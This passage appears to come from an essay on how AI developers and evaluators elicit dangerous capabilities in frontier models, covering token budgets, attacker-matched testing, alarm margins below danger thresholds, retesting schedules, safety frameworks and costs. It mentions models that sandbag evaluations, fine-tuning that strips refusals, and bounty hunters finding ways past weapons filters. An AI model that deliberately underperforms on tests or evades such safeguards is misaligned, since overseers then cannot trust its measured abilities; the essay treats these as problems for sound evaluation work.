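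AISI's longest task takes 12 hours, so its current tasks couldn't confirm a horizon of 98 hours. A tester can still report a range and compare it with the level that would be dangerous. If that level is 10 hours, the model has already passed it, whatever the shape of the curve. If it is 40 hours, whether the model reaches it depends entirely on the curve's shape, and the tester needs longer tasks and a larger budget to find out. Even 98 hours isn't an upper limit, because better tools or further training could extend the horizon.

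### Testing for a particular attacker

A tester can't raise the budget forever, and specifying the attacker gives a reason to stop. For new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) specifies a well-resourced team, such as a programme with millions of dollars and support from people who recently earned PhDs at leading universities. At AISI's costs, a billion tokens would cost about $200, so a team that spent $1 million on computing could make 5,000 attempts of that length. By contrast, the High biology threshold in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) concerns "novice" actors with only a basic relevant technical background.

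A test matched to one of these actors shows little about the other. It also goes out of date as prices fall, because a much poorer team can soon afford what once took a well-funded team's budget.

Testers who match an attacker's budget may still lack the attacker's skill, but they can check whether they do as well as outsiders. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a goal of building an internal method that finds at least as many serious ways past its biological and chemical weapons filters as all its bug bounty participants combined. Anthropic compared an automated system with bounties it ran from April to September 2026, and counted the goal as met in October. That comparison tested safeguards, but the same approach would work for capabilities. A company could give outside experts the model and a dangerous task, and see whether they got further than its own staff.

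To match an attacker who has an open-weight model, evaluators need to fine-tune it for the worst case, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. This fine-tuning can remove refusals and many kinds of sandbagging, but the results show only what one team achieved with its own data and methods. Someone may publish a better method after the weights are released.

OpenAI's framework also covers models that sandbag. The company plans either to find elicitation that overcomes the sandbagging or to use "a conservative upper bound" on what the model could do. A score after fine-tuning might serve as that bound. In the blind test described earlier, fine-tuning raised one sandbagger's hacking score by much more than the sandbagging had lowered it, so the bound would have overestimated the model's ability, which is safer than underestimating it.

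### Setting the alarm below the danger

Since an evaluation usually misses something, a company can act before the measured score reaches the dangerous level. If the danger starts at D and a determined actor could multiply the measured capability by g, the alarm should go off at

A = D / g

If the danger level is 40 hours and better elicitation could produce a sevenfold gain, the alarm would be set at 5.7 hours. But nobody knows the gain in advance, and it varies a lot. GPT-4 Turbo's score on Meta's overflow tests rose 20-fold with better elicitation, while METR's attempts to improve on OpenAI's own work with GPT-4 made little difference.

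Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, offer a way to think about a gap of unknown size. They place all dangers on one scale and treat the highest level the tests detect as a lower bound on the true one. The distance between the two varies randomly, depending on how sensitive the tests are. In the simplest version, the sensitivity r is the same at every level and the tests fall short by 1/r on average. When the model's true level reaches D, the probability that the alarm at A has already gone off is

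1 − e^(−r(D − A))

If the margin D − A equals the average shortfall, the alarm works in time 63% of the time. Doubling the margin raises this to 86%, and tripling it to 95%. If tests understate a model by 10 points on average, a company that wants 95% confidence has to set its alarm 30 points below the danger level. The exact figures depend on the assumption of constant sensitivity. The general lesson, that a margin covering only the average error will often be too small, is more robust.

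Real dangers don't fit on one scale, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that measuring the distribution of errors will usually be difficult. They suggest dividing effort between tests near the models' current estimated level and tests for much more severe dangers. Testing for the more severe dangers limits how long a big jump in capability could go unnoticed.

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, called for a sixfold buffer in effective compute, a measure of training compute that also counts improvements in efficiency. The policy also mentioned spending 1% of compute on elicitation. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced both with general requirements to match the effort expected of adversaries and to estimate informally how further progress would affect the results. It explained that specific methods go out of date and that the science wasn't mature enough to support a precise buffer.

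A review published with that change (Anthropic, 2026) found that the tests in one domain hadn't been designed to establish the buffer. Some evaluations had also left out basic techniques, such as letting the model write out its reasoning or taking the best of several answers. Anthropic thought the risk of having missed much was low. It was probably right to call sixfold arbitrary, but it could check whether it had met that number, whereas it is much harder to show that a company has failed to match "expected efforts".

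OpenAI's handling of Astra shows how a developer can act on an early warning that isn't tied to a number. After announcing that it couldn't rule out Critical hacking ability, OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened its protections. It confirmed the Critical level 25 days after the announcement, so waiting for proof would have lost it those weeks of preparation.

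### Testing again

A margin can't cover every method that people will invent later. Redwood proposes treating a changing world as a series of fixed periods and testing in each one against the methods then available. This works while the model stays on the developer's secure servers, because the developer can add safeguards or withdraw the model after a bad result. Once the weights are published, a later test can still reveal a danger, but the developer can no longer contain it.

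Frequent testing can also make each test worse. Anthropic extended the interval between its evaluations from three months to six. It found that the shorter interval led teams to prioritize frequency over thoroughness. Its last round on the three-month schedule was three days late, and Anthropic thought the delay had improved the elicitation.

Under version 3.4 of its policy, in force since July 2026, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report covering all its publicly deployed models every three to six months. It also publishes an analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. Because both triggers concern new models, the policy would let Anthropic wait for the next regular report if somebody published a scaffold that made an old model much more dangerous.

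The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) can rescore software vulnerabilities every day, much faster than evaluators can rescore AI models. It can do this because new evidence, such as published exploit code and recorded attacks, arrives constantly and takes little work to process. Evaluators have no comparable record of people misusing AI models, and they have to run a model again to get a new score.

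Testers could still do a version of this with less work by keeping a small set of tasks that a model narrowly fails and rerunning them whenever a better scaffold or training method appears. A success would trigger a full evaluation. OpenAI's framework similarly uses scalable tests for frequent releases and periodic "deeper dives" to check that those tests are still valid. Like EPSS, such a system would miss the kinds of change its designers didn't think to track.

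### What laws and companies promise

The law now requires more documentation than before but leaves much of the detail to companies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, an assessment from December 2025, describes the rules in the EU and California. Developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks can show that they meet their legal duties under the EU AI Act by signing its Code of Practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets specified criteria. The Code also recommends at least 20 business days for most evaluations, which gives testers time for elicitation. California requires large developers to publish their frameworks and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of their own commitments, although it isn't clear what counts as a violation. This rule gives companies a reason to promise little, because vague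 commitments are hard to violate.

| Framework | What it promises about capability testing | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | "Significant effort" to investigate the case for risk, and regular Risk Reports | Which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold |
| OpenAI, version 2, April 2025 | Elicitation designed to detect its High and Critical thresholds, and an upper bound for models that sandbag | How large that upper bound should be |

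Anthropic's policy has become less prescriptive. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the original commitment to pause development and deployment if the company couldn't put adequate protections in place before the next capability level. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It now commits to outside review of a Risk Report if the report covers a model that has crossed its threshold for automated AI research and omits information readers would need. The reviewers see the nearly complete report and can publicly criticise weak elicitation, but Anthropic doesn't commit to letting them elicit the model's capabilities themselves.

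Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was also revising its framework. In May, OpenAI (2026) had published a separate document on how its practices fit European and Californian rules, which kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has the same basic design as the other two, according to Barnett and Thiergart's 2024 description, in which the company tests for dangerous capabilities in current models and tries to predict them in future ones.

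The December 2025 assessment scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice on every criterion would have scored 54% overall. It would have scored 39% in risk analysis and evaluation, the area closest to elicitation and the lowest of the four areas. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept, and without that definition nobody can work out how large a safety margin should be.

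These scores measure only written commitments, so a company with a vague framework may still test very thoroughly. The scoring also involved subjective judgment, and Anthropic has rewritten its policy since then. Still, most of the frameworks gave outsiders little basis for judging whether a company had tried hard enough to elicit a model's capabilities.

### Delay and cost

The main objection to large margins is that they delay useful models. If every new model triggers a warning, the company either holds back safe products or learns to ignore the warnings. Anthropic adds that a developer who stops alone may not make anyone safer, because the companies with the weakest protections would then set the pace. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei calls a full pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, citing AI's benefits and the danger of authoritarian states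 building it first.

But Amodei also argues for slowing down enough to develop AI safely, and proposes laws that would require risk assessments, testing and audits. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company has paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security can keep up. Such laws would answer much of the objection about competitors, at least within the countries that adopted them.

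An alarm can also lead to another month of testing, or to limits on who may use the riskiest functions, instead of stopping a release. OpenAI planned to give Astra's advanced hacking abilities first to a small group of testers and then to more defenders, while releasing the rest of the model more widely. A false alarm then does much less damage than cancelling the product would, so a company can accept a wider margin. For open-weight models, a wide margin does mean delay, because a developer can't limit who uses published weights, but a mistaken release also can't be undone.

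The other objection is that thorough testing is expensive. Twenty times the token budget costs roughly 20 times as much. At $200 an attempt, five attempts at each of AISI's 71 narrow hacking tasks with a billion tokens would cost about $71,000. A company has to repeat this for each model, scaffold and fine-tuned version. AISI acknowledges that the most informative evaluations may be expensive.

Testers can avoid much of that cost by saving the largest budgets for the hardest tasks, as AISI does. Five attempts at each of its six longest tasks would cost about $6,000. AISI is also developing ways to forecast expensive results from cheaper runs, though the 98-hour example shows how wrong such forecasts could be. Even the full $71,000 is small for a company that trains frontier models. Anthropic's old figure of 1% would provide $1 million for elicitation on a $100 million training run. Constantin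 reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to its computing costs, so the company already accepts far larger safety expenses.

Expert time is a harder limit than the price of tokens. Cheaper tokens won't shorten work like the five months AISI spent building Zero Energy, and in biology they won't reduce the cost of the laboratory trials needed to check whether a model's advice works.
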